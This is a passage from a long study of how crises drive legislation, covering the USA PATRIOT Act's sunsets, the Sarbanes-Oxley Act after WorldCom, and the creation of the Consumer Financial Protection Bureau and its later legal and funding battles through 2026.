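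Three sections in the comparison were not in the department's draft. Representative Barney Frank of Massachusetts wrote what became section 223, which lets people sue the government if officials improperly disclose what surveillance has revealed about them. The other two, sections 201 and 202, cover wiretaps for terrorism and computer fraud. The Congressional Research Service finds them first in S. 1510, but two sections of the September 13 amendment have almost the same titles. Senators thus brought these wiretap powers, which have some of the clearest roots in earlier proposals, into the Act without a request from the Justice Department that autumn.

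### The charge of opportunism

Critics accused the government of using the attacks to obtain powers that Congress had refused when it had time to think. The subtitle of the ACLU's *Insatiable Appetite* (2002) refers to the government's demand for "new and unnecessary powers". James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had spent years opposing FBI surveillance plans, had expected something similar. O'Harrow reports his view that legislators with no time to study a problem use whatever is available. Nadler recalled that members who asked for time to consult outside experts were told that the ideas had been around for a long time, which he said "doesn't make them good ideas".

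The department's accounts of how it used the powers partly support this charge. It reported using voice-mail warrants against an ecstasy-smuggling ring and nationwide warrants in child pornography cases. An investigation under the computer-fraud section turned into a drug case. The department had justified emergency disclosures with a brief reference to cyberterrorism, and Congress heard that they would protect critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service found no reported use for that purpose, and the examples included a bomb threat against a school and the rescue of an abducted girl. These may well be good uses, but they show that the attacks helped to pass general police powers, just as thalidomide had helped to pass Kefauver's unrelated rule on drug effectiveness.

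At the 2003 hearing, Dinh replied to the critics that Congress had "updated the law to the technology". He argued that section 216 applied the existing standard for telephone numbers to the Internet and left the contents of messages protected. He defended section 215 by comparing it with the grand jury subpoena, which prosecutors had long used to get business records. In 1997, for example, a Florida grand jury investigating the murder of the designer Gianni Versace subpoenaed records from public libraries.

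Orin Kerr, a law professor who had worked in the department's computer-crime section, also testified. In a 2003 law-review article, he argued that the Act made only minor changes to Internet surveillance law and added several privacy protections. An account by the subcommittee's chairman, Steve Chabot, supports Kerr on e-mail. Chabot said that before the Act, the department was already collecting e-mail addresses under the pen-register law. That law covered only numbers, but the department reasoned that computers store names as ones and zeros. The same reasoning would apply to the text of a message. Section 216 permitted what investigators were already doing but explicitly excluded content, and it required records of how the FBI used its monitoring software.

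The update argument is strong for section 216 and reasonable for voice mail, where the old rule depended on who owned the tape. But Congress could also have made the rules consistent by protecting stored e-mail as strictly as voice mail. The argument is weakest for section 215. A business that receives a grand jury subpoena can ask a court to cancel it. The 2001 Act provided no such procedure for section 215 orders, and it barred recipients from telling anyone about an order except the people needed to comply with it.

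### The sunsets and the renewal of 2006

The strongest check on the new powers came from Dick Armey, the House majority leader and one of the most conservative members of Congress. At the September 19 meeting, he was already discussing a sunset, a date on which the powers would expire unless Congress renewed them. Leahy also wanted a sunset but lacked the votes in the Senate, so he relied on the House. In the final talks, both men pressed for a two-year sunset. The administration wanted no time limit but eventually accepted four years.

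Section 224 of the Act set sixteen provisions of Title II to expire on December 31, 2005, but let officials keep using them in investigations that had begun earlier. The choice of provisions did not closely follow the public controversy. Delayed-notice searches and e-mail tracing were permanent, and the right to sue over leaks would expire along with the powers it was meant to restrain.

Both chambers passed renewal bills in July 2005. The compromise between them cleared the House on December 14, but senators who thought its safeguards too weak refused to end debate on it. Congress extended the old provisions to February 3 and then to March 10, 2006, while negotiators drafted a second bill with three more protections. Bush signed both bills on March 9. They made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization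 Act of 2005*, and set a new expiry date of December 31, 2009, for roving wiretaps and business records. The same date applied to a 2004 power to watch "lone wolf" suspects who had no known link to a foreign group. A speaker in the Congressional Record (2005) recalled that the House had wanted the provisions to expire after ten years and offered seven, while the Senate insisted on four.

The renewal added many of the safeguards that Section 215 had lacked. The FBI had to state facts showing that the records were relevant to an investigation, and one of three senior officials had to approve requests for library, medical, tax and similar records. Recipients could consult a lawyer and challenge an order in court, though they had to wait a year before contesting the ban on disclosing it. The Justice Department's inspector general had to audit how the FBI had used the section since 2002.

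In a memo to the negotiators, the ACLU credited the sunsets with prompting this second look at a "hastily enacted law", the usual argument for putting expiry dates in emergency legislation. But *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*, a book chapter on the renewal, says that during the review the administration gave Congress almost none of the concrete details it needed to judge whether the powers had worked. Congress kept extending the three remaining temporary powers for more than a decade. In March 2020 the House left Washington without voting on another extension, according to press reports listed by Congressional Dish (2021), a podcast about Congress, and section 215 expired.

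## WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002

The energy-trading company Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Congress began investigating at once, but by the following June a bill to regulate auditors had no date for a Senate vote, and its opponents thought the public had lost interest. Then, on June 25, 2002, the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary costs as investments, which made it look profitable. President Bush signed the bill five weeks later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* (2002), some people called it the most far-reaching securities law since those that followed the crash of 1929.

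### From Enron to a stalled Senate bill

The Republican-controlled House moved first. Representative Michael Oxley of Ohio, who chaired the Financial Services Committee, introduced a bill on February 14, and the House passed it 334 to 90 on April 24, after a single day of debate. The bill called for a new regulator of auditors but left its design to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock markets. Democrats wanted to make chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, but the committee rejected the proposal 30 to 29. The full House then rejected the Democrats' tougher substitute bill 219 to 202. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005) explains that most Democrats then voted for Oxley's bill because opposing it would have been hard to defend in an election year.

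Democrats controlled the Senate by one vote, and Senator Paul Sarbanes of Maryland chaired its Banking Committee. He held ten hearings between February 12 and March 21. The witnesses included five former SEC chairmen, three of the agency's former chief accountants, the heads of pension funds and accounting firms, and former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker.

Sarbanes needed until the end of May to write a bill that every Democrat on the committee would accept. He gave up a provision requiring companies to count stock options as an expense. Republicans then filed 123 amendments, 77 of them from Phil Gramm, the committee's former chairman. A bill approved on party lines would probably have failed on the floor, so Sarbanes negotiated with Michael Enzi of Wyoming, who had sponsored the Republican alternative and was the only certified public accountant in the Senate. Enzi wanted accountants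 on the new regulator's board and got two of its five seats for them. His support brought other Republicans with him, and on June 18 the committee approved the bill 17 to 4, with six of its ten Republicans in favor.

Even this did not secure a vote of the full Senate. Tom Daschle, the majority leader, could only offer to try for one after the August recess. On June 10 the *New York Times* had reported waning enthusiasm in Congress for tougher controls, and opponents of the bill were saying that the moment for acting on Enron had passed.

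### What WorldCom changed

After WorldCom's disclosure, Daschle rescheduled the bill for July and predicted eighty votes for it. Gramm, who had thought the movement for legislation was over, stopped trying to block the bill. The trade paper *Legal Times* later wrote that the accounting industry's lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit". Romano cites a count of 471 stories about corporate scandals on the main television networks' evening news between January and July 2002, compared with 52 in the same months of 2001.

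Senate debate opened on July 8. Republican leaders, who had opposed the bill in committee, asked for a vote to cut debate short because they expected to get a better result in conference with the House, whose milder bill they preferred. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill on July 15 by 97 votes to 0, and the conferees began work within days.

The Republican plan failed because the news kept getting worse. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on July 21. Two days later the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell to a low more than a third below its level a year earlier. Sarbanes told the Senate that the negotiators reached agreement on the evening of July 24 (Congressional Record, 2002). Under the conference report, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2002), the House gave up its own text and accepted the Senate's with amendments. On July 25 the House approved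 the result by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. Bush signed it on July 30.

Sarbanes's committee had finished its text a week before WorldCom's disclosure, so the scandal had little effect on most of the Act's content. It did bring the vote forward by at least two months, and it left House Republicans unable to bargain for their own version. Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey, a member of the Banking Committee, said the bill would have lost momentum without WorldCom and the other scandals that followed Enron. The Elixir deaths of 1937, by contrast, had affected a bill's content more than its passage.

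| Subject | House bill, April | Senate committee bill, June | Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator of auditors | SEC decides its structure | Congress sets up a five-member board | As in the Senate bill |
| Auditors' other services | SEC's existing limits, plus two services | Eight named services banned, and the board may add more | As in the Senate bill |
| Audit committees | No rule on independence | All members independent of management | As in the Senate bill |
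| Executives certify accounts | Rejected | Required | Required, with criminal penalties |
| Company loans to executives | Disclosure | Disclosure within seven days | Banned |

### Where the main parts came from

The accounting profession had supervised itself since 1977 through a Public Oversight Board, which voted in January 2002 to disband after the SEC and the profession drew up plans to reorganize the system without consulting it. The Senate Banking Committee took much of the design for a successor from a bill by Corzine and Senator Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, and added Enzi's amendment. The committee's report on the bill, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), explains how the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would work. Any firm that audits public companies must register with the board, which sets auditing standards and can fine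 firms or bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least every three years. Public companies must fund the board through a compulsory fee, because the profession had hampered earlier overseers by withholding money.

The limits on auditors' other services had the longest history. A Senate subcommittee had studied the subject in 1977, when consulting was a much smaller business for accounting firms. Management consulting brought in 22 percent of the five largest firms' average revenue in 1988 and half by 1999. Critics argued that auditors would hesitate to challenge a company's accounts if they also hoped to sell consulting to its managers.

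Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2000, tried to stop most of this work by regulation. He created panels to study auditor independence, and when it became clear they would not recommend a ban, he used the press to undermine them. The accountants' lawyer, Harvey Pitt, organized strong support for them from both parties in Congress. Levitt was also running out of time, since the Clinton administration was about to leave office. In November 2000 he settled for a rule that made companies disclose what they paid their auditors. The rule also restricted nine services, but SEC guidelines and the profession's own rules already limited seven of them.

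Levitt had also wanted to ban auditors from designing a client's financial computer systems and from running its internal audits. Congress banned both in 2002, after the accounting firms had offered to stop. Levitt and his former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, advised the Democrats who drafted the legislation, while Pitt, whom Bush had made chairman of the SEC, supported a version closer to the House bill. The managers of large pension funds asked for a ban on all non-audit services. The committee instead banned a list of services and let a company's audit committee, the directors who deal with the auditor, approve any others.

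The certification rule came from a ten-point plan that Bush announced on March 7, 2002, under which chief executives would vouch for their companies' financial statements every quarter. Senator Zell Miller of Georgia worked with the committee to turn this proposal into section 302. House Republicans had voted down a similar one. Executives already had to sign the annual report and were liable for knowingly filing a false one. Section 302 also made chief executives and finance chiefs responsible for their companies' internal controls, the procedures that keep accounts accurate.

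Section 404 requires management to assess the same controls every year and the auditor to check the assessment. Congress had imposed a similar rule on banks in 1991. In 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that auditors report on internal controls. The accountants' professional body agreed, but the SEC did not adopt the idea. Charles Bowsher, who had led the office until that year, proposed such a rule to the Banking Committee in March 2002. The committee wrote that it did not intend the auditor's check to be a basis for higher fees, but fees rose.

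### What senators added on the floor

Senators could see that the bill was going to pass and tried to attach their own proposals to it. Gramm counted 36 Republicans with amendments to offer and 58 amendments from Democrats, some of them on bankruptcy law and the federal appeals court for the western states. The vote to limit debate stopped most of these. John McCain and Carl Levin failed to get a vote on the accounting treatment of stock options, the issue Sarbanes had dropped in the spring. Three amendments that did pass changed the Act substantially:

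- Patrick Leahy's amendment raised criminal penalties for securities fraud and protected employees who report it. It also gave defrauded investors longer to sue: two years from discovering the fraud, up to a limit of five years after it happened.
- An amendment by Joseph Biden and Orrin Hatch made it a crime for executives to certify false reports knowingly.
- Charles Schumer and Dianne Feinstein's amendment banned most company loans to directors and executive officers.

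The first of these was also an older text. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved Leahy's proposals that spring, after voting 11 to 7 against a Republican attempt to remove the longer deadline for lawsuits. Investors' lawyers had wanted a longer deadline since a Supreme Court ruling in 1991, and Congress had refused it in 1995. Gramm used the Senate's rules to split the deadline from the popular criminal penalties, a move that threatened to hold up the whole bill. He withdrew it when both sides agreed on clearer wording and on a vote to end debate.

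The ban on loans to company officers had no such history. State law had allowed the loans for decades with little argument, and the Banking Committee had decided only to require disclosure. Sarbanes told the Senate on July 8 that some witnesses had given good reasons for lending to officers on occasion. The next day, in a speech on Wall Street, Bush called on company boards to stop the loans. Schumer offered his amendment on July 12, saying the White House supported it, and the Senate accepted it at once without debate or a recorded vote. Lawyers soon worried that the wording also covered ordinary arrangements, such as some life insurance policies and help with exercising stock options.

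### Romano's case against the governance rules

Romano criticizes four of the Act's rules, but not its oversight board: independent audit committees, the limits on auditors' other services, certification, and the ban on loans. Until then, federal securities law had mostly required disclosure and had left companies' internal organization to the states, none of which required any of these four practices. She argues that most of them were "recycled ideas" that people like Levitt had promoted for years and now presented as the answer to Enron. In her view, the clearest case of such opportunism was a separate campaign finance law, which had stalled before the scandal and passed in 2002, although Enron's political donations had nothing to do with the company's collapse.

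She then asks whether research supported the four rules, and counts the studies.

| Rule | Studies | Findings, as Romano counts them |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committees made up only of independent directors | 16 | 10 found no improvement, 1 had mixed results, 5 found an improvement |
| Limits on auditors' other services | 25 | 15 found no link to audit quality, 1 found none at the largest firms, 3 found better audits; 5 found worse audits, 1 only in one version of its model |
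| Ban on loans | 1 | Loans slightly increased executives' shareholdings |
| Certification | 2 | 1 found no effect on share prices, 1 found a gain for banks that certified early |

Romano considers three of the five favorable studies of audit committees unreliable. On auditors' other services, she also cites a panel that reviewed 126 audits in 2000. In 37 of them, the auditor had done other work for the client besides tax advice. The panel found no case in which this work had harmed the audit, and found that it had helped in about a quarter of the 37.

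According to Romano, Congress overlooked this research because it was legislating in an emergency. The collapse of Enron and Arthur Andersen had silenced the groups that would normally have objected, and few legislators looked at the governance rules. Of the 53 senators who spoke on the bill in July, 21 mentioned the limits on other services, but only nine mentioned certification, eight audit committee independence and six loans, usually in a list of things they supported. She recommends making the four rules optional and having Congress routinely review laws passed in a crisis.

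Her evidence is strongest on audit committees. Most of those studies agree, and Congress could have read several in 2002. But the stock exchanges had required independent audit committees since 1999, so the rule changed less than her criticism suggests. Congress had less evidence on auditors' other services. Companies began to disclose the fees for these services only in 2001, and thirteen of the 25 studies are dated 2003 or later, although some of these had circulated as drafts. Averages across many companies are also a weak guide to rare disasters, because a conflict of interest that ruins one audit in a thousand would hardly affect them, even if it could cause another Enron.

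The record also doesn't suggest that ready-made ideas were the main problem. Romano calls the loan ban "self-evidently a public policy error", and it was the only one of the four rules that nobody had been promoting beforehand. The older draft was more careful on loans. Sarbanes's committee had heard testimony about them and chosen the milder rule, which the Senate then replaced in a few minutes.

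Other law professors objected to this criticism of the Act. In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) conceded that the drafting was uneven, but attributed the ferocity of the criticism to the Act's rejection of a favorite academic theory, that competition among the states steadily improves corporate law. He thought the Act had improved corporate governance, though he admitted that nobody yet had firm data on whether some of its provisions were worth their cost. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, also questioned what they called the received wisdom. Romano's label nevertheless lasted, and Davis (2015) noted that Stephen Bainbridge, another law professor, applied it to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

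### Coffee's defense of laws passed after a scandal

John Coffee, a Columbia law professor who had testified at Sarbanes's hearings, took the opposite view in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argued that investors face a collective action problem. Millions of them each have too small a stake in honest accounts to justify organizing, while banks, companies and auditors have large stakes and permanent lobbyists. In ordinary times the organized side wins. A scandal or crash makes investors angry enough that politicians can gain by taking their side, and reform can briefly pass. Once the anger fades, the industry weakens the law through exemptions, lenient rules and small enforcement budgets. Coffee called this rise and fall the regulatory sine curve.

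Coffee and Romano disagree mostly about what would happen without a crisis. Romano assumes that calmer debate, with business and the accountants at full strength, produces better law. Coffee thinks it usually produces no law for investors, so a rule that Congress should wait for calm would in practice favor the industry. Levitt's defeat in 2000 fits both accounts. Romano can point out that Levitt's own panels had found no evidence of harm. Coffee can point out that the accountants beat a determined regulator with the help of both parties, during a stock-market boom and with no scandal to weaken them.

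### Costs, benefits and exemptions

*SOX after Ten Years* (2014), by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, is the most thorough review of the evidence, covering more than 120 papers. Direct compliance costs were substantial, mainly because of section 404, and fell most heavily on smaller companies. They later declined, partly because the oversight board issued a simpler auditing standard in 2007. In surveys, executives and investors reported that the Act had improved financial reporting. Research on indirect costs, such as whether the Act discouraged companies from selling shares to the public, was inconclusive. Congress had applied most of the rules to nearly all public companies at about the same time, so researchers had few unaffected companies for comparison. The review does not support Romano's confidence that the rules were useless, or any precise claim that their benefits covered their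 costs.

Congress has since narrowed section 404 twice. In 2010 it permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the auditor's check on internal controls. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act of April 2012 extended the exemption to newly listed companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue, for up to five years after they go public. Both laws kept management's yearly assessment. Coffee saw the 2012 law as the downward half of his curve, with business lobbies recovering what they had lost ten years earlier. But the exemptions removed the costliest requirement from the companies that could least afford it, and left the oversight board and the limits on auditors' other services in place.

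## From a 2007 article to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes and enforces federal rules on mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and other consumer financial products. Congress created it in Title X of the Dodd-Frank Act, the overhaul of financial regulation that President Barack Obama signed on July 21, 2010. The idea came from a 2007 magazine article by Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor who studied bankruptcy. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, her proposal had been in print for more than a year, but no member of Congress had introduced a bill to carry it out. Obama signed Dodd-Frank 22 months after Lehman's failure, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had become law five weeks after WorldCom's disclosure.

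### A safety commission for loans

Warren's *Unsafe at Any Rate*, published in the summer 2007 issue of the policy journal *Democracy*, opens by comparing mortgages to toasters. Warren wrote that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but a homeowner could refinance with a mortgage that had the same chance of putting the family on the street, and the lender did not have to disclose the odds. She credited the difference to regulation, above all to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency founded in 1972 that can set standards for household goods, order recalls and ban dangerous products.

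Credit had regulators too, but their powers depended on what kind of company made the loan. In 2005, federally regulated banks and thrifts issued 23 percent of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Bank holding companies issued another 25 percent under different federal oversight, and companies with no federal supervisor issued the remaining 52 percent. A lender that disliked its regulator could reorganize under another. The Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators had some power over predatory lending, but their main job was to keep banks sound, so Warren thought they focused more on bank profits than on customers. She also considered the statutes too detailed to keep up with the market. The Truth in Lending Act specified the type size for disclosures but did not deal with negative amortization, where a debt grows because the payments don't cover the interest.

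Warren's Financial Product Safety Commission would set guidelines for disclosure, collect data on how people used financial products, review new products, and require companies to change dangerous ones before selling them. The last power resembles the review of new drugs that Congress introduced in 1938. She left most institutional questions open, including how many commissioners there would be, how the commission would be funded, and which powers existing regulators would lose. She was content for the commission either to stand alone or to join the product safety agency.

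The toaster comparison left unanswered an obvious objection from economists, that competition should drive out bad loans as customers move to better ones. *Making Credit Safer* (Bar-Gill and Warren, 2008), published in a law review two months after Lehman's failure, addressed this objection. Oren Bar-Gill, a law professor at New York University, and Warren argued that borrowers make predictable mistakes and that lenders design products around them. A card with a low opening rate and high later fees attracts people who underestimate how much they will borrow. A rival with one clear price looks expensive and loses business, so competition rewards the lenders that best hide what their products cost. According to a summary by the trade publication PYMNTS, *What's Next with the Consumer Financial Protection Board*, the article put the cost of one such mistake, paying card interest while keeping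 money in low-yielding savings, at $200 a year. Poorer people and racial minorities were the most likely to bear these costs.

Bar-Gill and Warren concluded that credit needed a single federal regulator with both the authority and the incentive to protect borrowers. The bank regulators had the authority but little incentive to use it. The law professor Richard Epstein, who opposed their conclusion, wrote for the Hoover Institution that few academic publications had influenced the law as directly as theirs.

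### Short bills and a long one

Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois, the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, introduced the first bill, the Consumer Credit Safety Commission Act, on September 26, 2008, eleven days after Lehman failed. A House companion followed on October 3, the day Congress passed the bank rescue. Durbin's text, which takes up five pages or less of the Congressional Record, would have given the commission power to ban abusive credit practices and restrict others. Congress took no further action on it, according to ProPublica's *Consumer Credit Safety Commission Act of 2008*. So Congress had a drafted bill within two weeks of the crash, though no committee had examined it and President Bush's administration had not asked for it.

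Warren and her daughter, Amelia Warren Tyagi, repeated the toaster comparison in *Protect Financial Consumers* (2008), part of a *Harper's* forum on how to save capitalism. Warren also became chair of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which the bank rescue law had set up to monitor how the Treasury spent the money. Congress had asked the panel for a report on regulatory reform. In January 2009, less than two years after Warren published her proposal, the panel's report made it an official recommendation to Congress, calling for a single federal regulator for consumer credit products. The report also recommended giving states more freedom to apply their own consumer laws to national banks. The panel's two Republican appointees dissented.

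Durbin tried again on March 10, 2009, with Senators Charles Schumer and Edward Kennedy. Warren joined him and Representative William Delahunt of Massachusetts at the press conference, according to Delahunt's release, *Delahunt, Durbin To Introduce Legislation Creating A Financial Products Safety Commission* (2009). The new bill, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Product Safety Commission Act of 2009*, settled several questions that the article had left open:

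- The commission would have five members, no more than three from one party, whom the president could remove only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- It would cover deposit accounts and payment services as well as credit.
- It could ban products or product features outright, and its rules would override weaker ones from other federal agencies.
- Its money would come from Congress through appropriations.

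Durbin avoided the hardest drafting problem by letting ten agencies, from the Federal Reserve to the Federal Trade Commission, keep their existing powers and placing his proposed commission above them. This kept the bill short, but it would also have preserved much of the overlap that Warren had complained about. Nine days later Obama made the toaster comparison on *The Tonight Show*, a sign of how far her argument had spread.

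The Treasury's white paper of June 17, *Financial Regulatory Reform: A New Foundation*, proposed a Consumer Financial Protection Agency that would take over the consumer powers of the existing regulators. This was harder to draft, because moving powers between agencies requires amending each statute that grants them, dividing the staff, and deciding who examines a bank during the transition. Title X of the final Act takes up more than 150 pages of the statute book. Nobody had written anything like it before the crisis, and the Treasury sent Congress its full legislative text on June 30, nine and a half months after Lehman failed.

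### What Congress changed

| Design choice | Durbin's bill, March 2009 | Treasury draft, June 2009 | House bill, December 2009 | Senate bill, May 2010 | Act, July 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Five commissioners | Five-member board | A director at first, then five commissioners | One director | One director |
| Place in government | Independent | Independent | Independent | Inside the Federal Reserve | Inside the Federal Reserve |
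| Money | Appropriations | Partly fees on firms | Federal Reserve transfer and fees on firms | Federal Reserve transfer | Federal Reserve transfer, with a cap |
| "Plain vanilla" products | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Car dealers | Covered | Covered | Mostly exempt | Covered | Mostly exempt |

The "plain vanilla" rule was the first provision dropped. It would have let the agency define simple, standard mortgages and other products and require companies to offer them prominently beside their own. The idea came from behavioral research, some of it by Michael Barr, the assistant Treasury secretary who worked on the draft. It was not in Warren's article. Banks objected that the government would be designing their products. Representative Barney Frank of Massachusetts, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, told fellow Democrats on September 22, 2009, that he would drop the rule,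 and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner accepted the change the next day. The rule had been before Congress for less than three months, so its supporters had had little time to get people used to the idea, a process Kingdon calls "softening up."

Car dealers won their exemption in Frank's committee. Representative John Campbell of California, a Republican and former dealer, proposed it, and the committee approved it 47 to 21. Dealers argued that they only arrange loans and that the agency would still supervise most of the lenders behind them. But a dealer can earn more by arranging a loan at a higher rate than the buyer qualifies for. Warren had criticized mortgage brokers for much the same practice, giving the example of a family that qualified for a 6.5 percent mortgage but got one at 9.5 percent because the broker could collect a fee for the difference. The Defense Department wanted dealers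 covered because bad car loans were hurting soldiers, and Obama opposed the exemption. The Senate left it out of its bill but later voted 60 to 30 to tell its negotiators to accept it. The presence of dealers in every congressional district probably influenced lawmakers more than the merits of the exemption did.

Frank also replaced the board the Treasury had proposed with a single director. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees the Federal Trade Commission, preferred a commission. As a compromise, the House bill gave the agency a director at first and five commissioners later. A director can act faster, and a commission can deadlock when a seat is empty, but commissioners from both parties make it harder for a new president to reverse an agency's course. Representative Walt Minnick, an Idaho Democrat, offered an amendment to replace the proposed agency with a council of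 existing regulators. It failed by 208 votes to 223. The bill passed on December 11, 2009, by 223 to 202, with no Republican votes.

The vote count in the Senate determined where the agency would go. In January 2010 the Democrats lost a special election in Massachusetts and with it their sixtieth seat, so they needed at least one Republican to end debate. Christopher Dodd, who now chaired the Banking Committee, had proposed an independent agency the previous November. After his talks with Richard Shelby, the committee's senior Republican, broke down in February, he turned to Bob Corker of Tennessee, who was willing to consider a consumer bureau inside the Federal Reserve. Dodd put it there in his March bill, although the agency's supporters blamed the Federal Reserve for failing to stop predatory lending. No Republican on the committee voted for the bill.

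Dodd made the bureau largely independent within the Federal Reserve. The president appoints the director for five years with the Senate's consent. The Federal Reserve Board may not block the bureau's rules, direct its staff or intervene in its cases. Each year the Board must transfer the amount the director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap that rose to 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Being inside the Federal Reserve therefore gave the bureau funding that did not depend on yearly votes in Congress. In return, a council of financial regulators can set aside a bureau rule by a two-thirds vote if it threatens the safety of the banking system.

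Title X is an example of floor preemption because states kept the right to pass stronger consumer laws. But a Senate amendment preserved national banks' exemption from state laws that significantly interfere with their business. This changed existing law less than the Treasury had wanted. The House approved the final bill on June 30, 2010, by 237 votes to 192. The Senate approved it on July 15 by 60 to 39, with three Republicans supplying the votes the Democrats lacked.

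### How its backers kept the idea alive

Warren fits the description of a policy entrepreneur better than anyone else in the cases so far. She had published a remedy before the public knew there was an emergency, and she repeated it in a law review, a popular magazine, an official report and testimony to Congress. In *Regulatory Restructuring*, presented to the House Financial Services Committee in June 2009, Warren (2009) summed up the problem as "the credit market is broken". She also rejected compromise in public. In March 2010, as senators discussed weaker versions, she said that her first choice was a strong agency and her second was no agency at all "and plenty of blood and teeth left on the floor".

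Elizabeth Warren lacked an organization. More than fifty groups had backed Durbin's bill in March 2009, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Durbin, Schumer Propose New Credit Safety Agency for Consumers* (2009). That June, consumer, labor and civil rights groups launched Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of about 200 organizations that lobbied on the whole financial bill and made the consumer agency a priority. The bank regulators did not want to lose their powers, and the US Chamber of Commerce ran advertisements warning that the agency might regulate a local butcher who let customers pay later.

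Americans for Financial Reform argued effectively against leaving the work with the existing regulators. Those agencies already had power to stop unfair mortgage lending, but the Federal Reserve didn't complete its rules until July 2008, almost a decade after experts began to warn about subprime loans. Giving the same agencies more power, the coalition argued, would therefore not help. This made the crisis evidence for a new institution, whereas Elixir Sulfanilamide had only shown that an existing one needed more authority. In the negotiations, the coalition won a bureau with its own funding and the power to write rules, but failed to get car dealers covered.

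The lack of a prepared statute explains only part of the 22 months. It accounts for most of the first nine and a half, although a ready draft in September 2008 would still have needed the signature of a president who had not asked for it. After June 2009 Congress had complete text but took almost thirteen more months, because Democrats were also writing the health insurance law, the bureau was only one title of a very large bill, and the banks, unlike the accountants after WorldCom, kept lobbying effectively. The unfinished design was also connected to the delay, because questions that Warren had left open in 2007, such as who would lead the agency and where it would sit, were still open in 2010 and gave opponents something to bargain over. The analogy survived these negotiations, but the bureau did not get the power that the analogy most clearly implied, which was to approve new loans before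 companies sell them. The bureau can write rules against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

### The director and the money in court

The bureau opened on July 21, 2011 (*Democracy*, 2011). Warren had spent almost a year setting it up, but Obama did not nominate her as director because Senate Republicans opposed her. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would confirm no director until Congress replaced the post with a board and put the bureau's budget under appropriations, both of which were features of Durbin's 2009 bill. The Act gave some of the bureau's powers over companies other than banks only to a confirmed director, so the bureau could not use those powers until Obama installed Richard Cordray in January 2012 without the Senate's consent. The Senate did not confirm Cordray until July 2013.

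In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), a law firm that had refused to give the bureau documents argued that the president must be free to dismiss its director. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. It struck out the clause that allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but left the rest of the bureau intact. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Congress could turn the bureau into a commission. A 1935 precedent still protected some commissioners from dismissal, so Durbin's design, unlike the 2010 design, would probably have survived the challenge.

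The funding clause, however, survived. A group of payday lenders argued that Congress had given up its constitutional control of spending by letting the bureau draw funds from the Federal Reserve indefinitely. The Court rejected this argument 7–2 in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation needs only to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it. Dodd's funding arrangement had kept the bureau running while House Republicans tried for years to cut its budget.

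The loss in 2020 mattered most after the 2024 election. President Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, on February 1, 2025, and within a week Russell Vought, the White House budget director, was running the bureau as acting director. Chopra's five-year term had begun in October 2021, and under the protection Congress wrote in 2010, he could have stayed until October 2026 unless the president found cause to remove him. A commission probably would not have fared better. In May 2025 Trump also dismissed three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, Warren's original model, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out of office while their lawsuit continued.

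### An agency whose leaders want to close it

Trump and Vought have both said they want to close the bureau, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO releases first report on CFPB cuts* (2026). Only Congress can abolish it. In July 2025 Congress instead cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, the law firm Orrick (2026) reports. It did so through a budget reconciliation bill, which does not need 60 Senate votes. Because the bureau is funded outside appropriations, it had avoided a yearly budget fight, but Congress could still lower the cap by passing a new law. Coffee's theory predicts this kind of retreat.

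The Act created a second weakness by funding the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings" without defining the phrase. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it meant profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was losing money at the time, so on this reading there was nothing to draw, and Vought declined to ask for more. The drafters had tried to protect the bureau from Congress and had not planned for a director who didn't want the funding. Three federal district judges have rejected the Office's reading, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026). The latest, Ann Aiken of Oregon, ruled on September 25, 2026 that earnings means revenue before expenses and that the acting director has a duty to request what the bureau reasonably needs. She also found a violation of the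 separation of powers, which Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) describes as the first constitutional ruling in the dispute.

The effect on the bureau's work has been large. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gives the best account in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026.

| Measure | What GAO found |
|---|---|
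| Examinations under way | Closed 83 percent |
| Enforcement cases | Dismissed or withdrew 57 percent |
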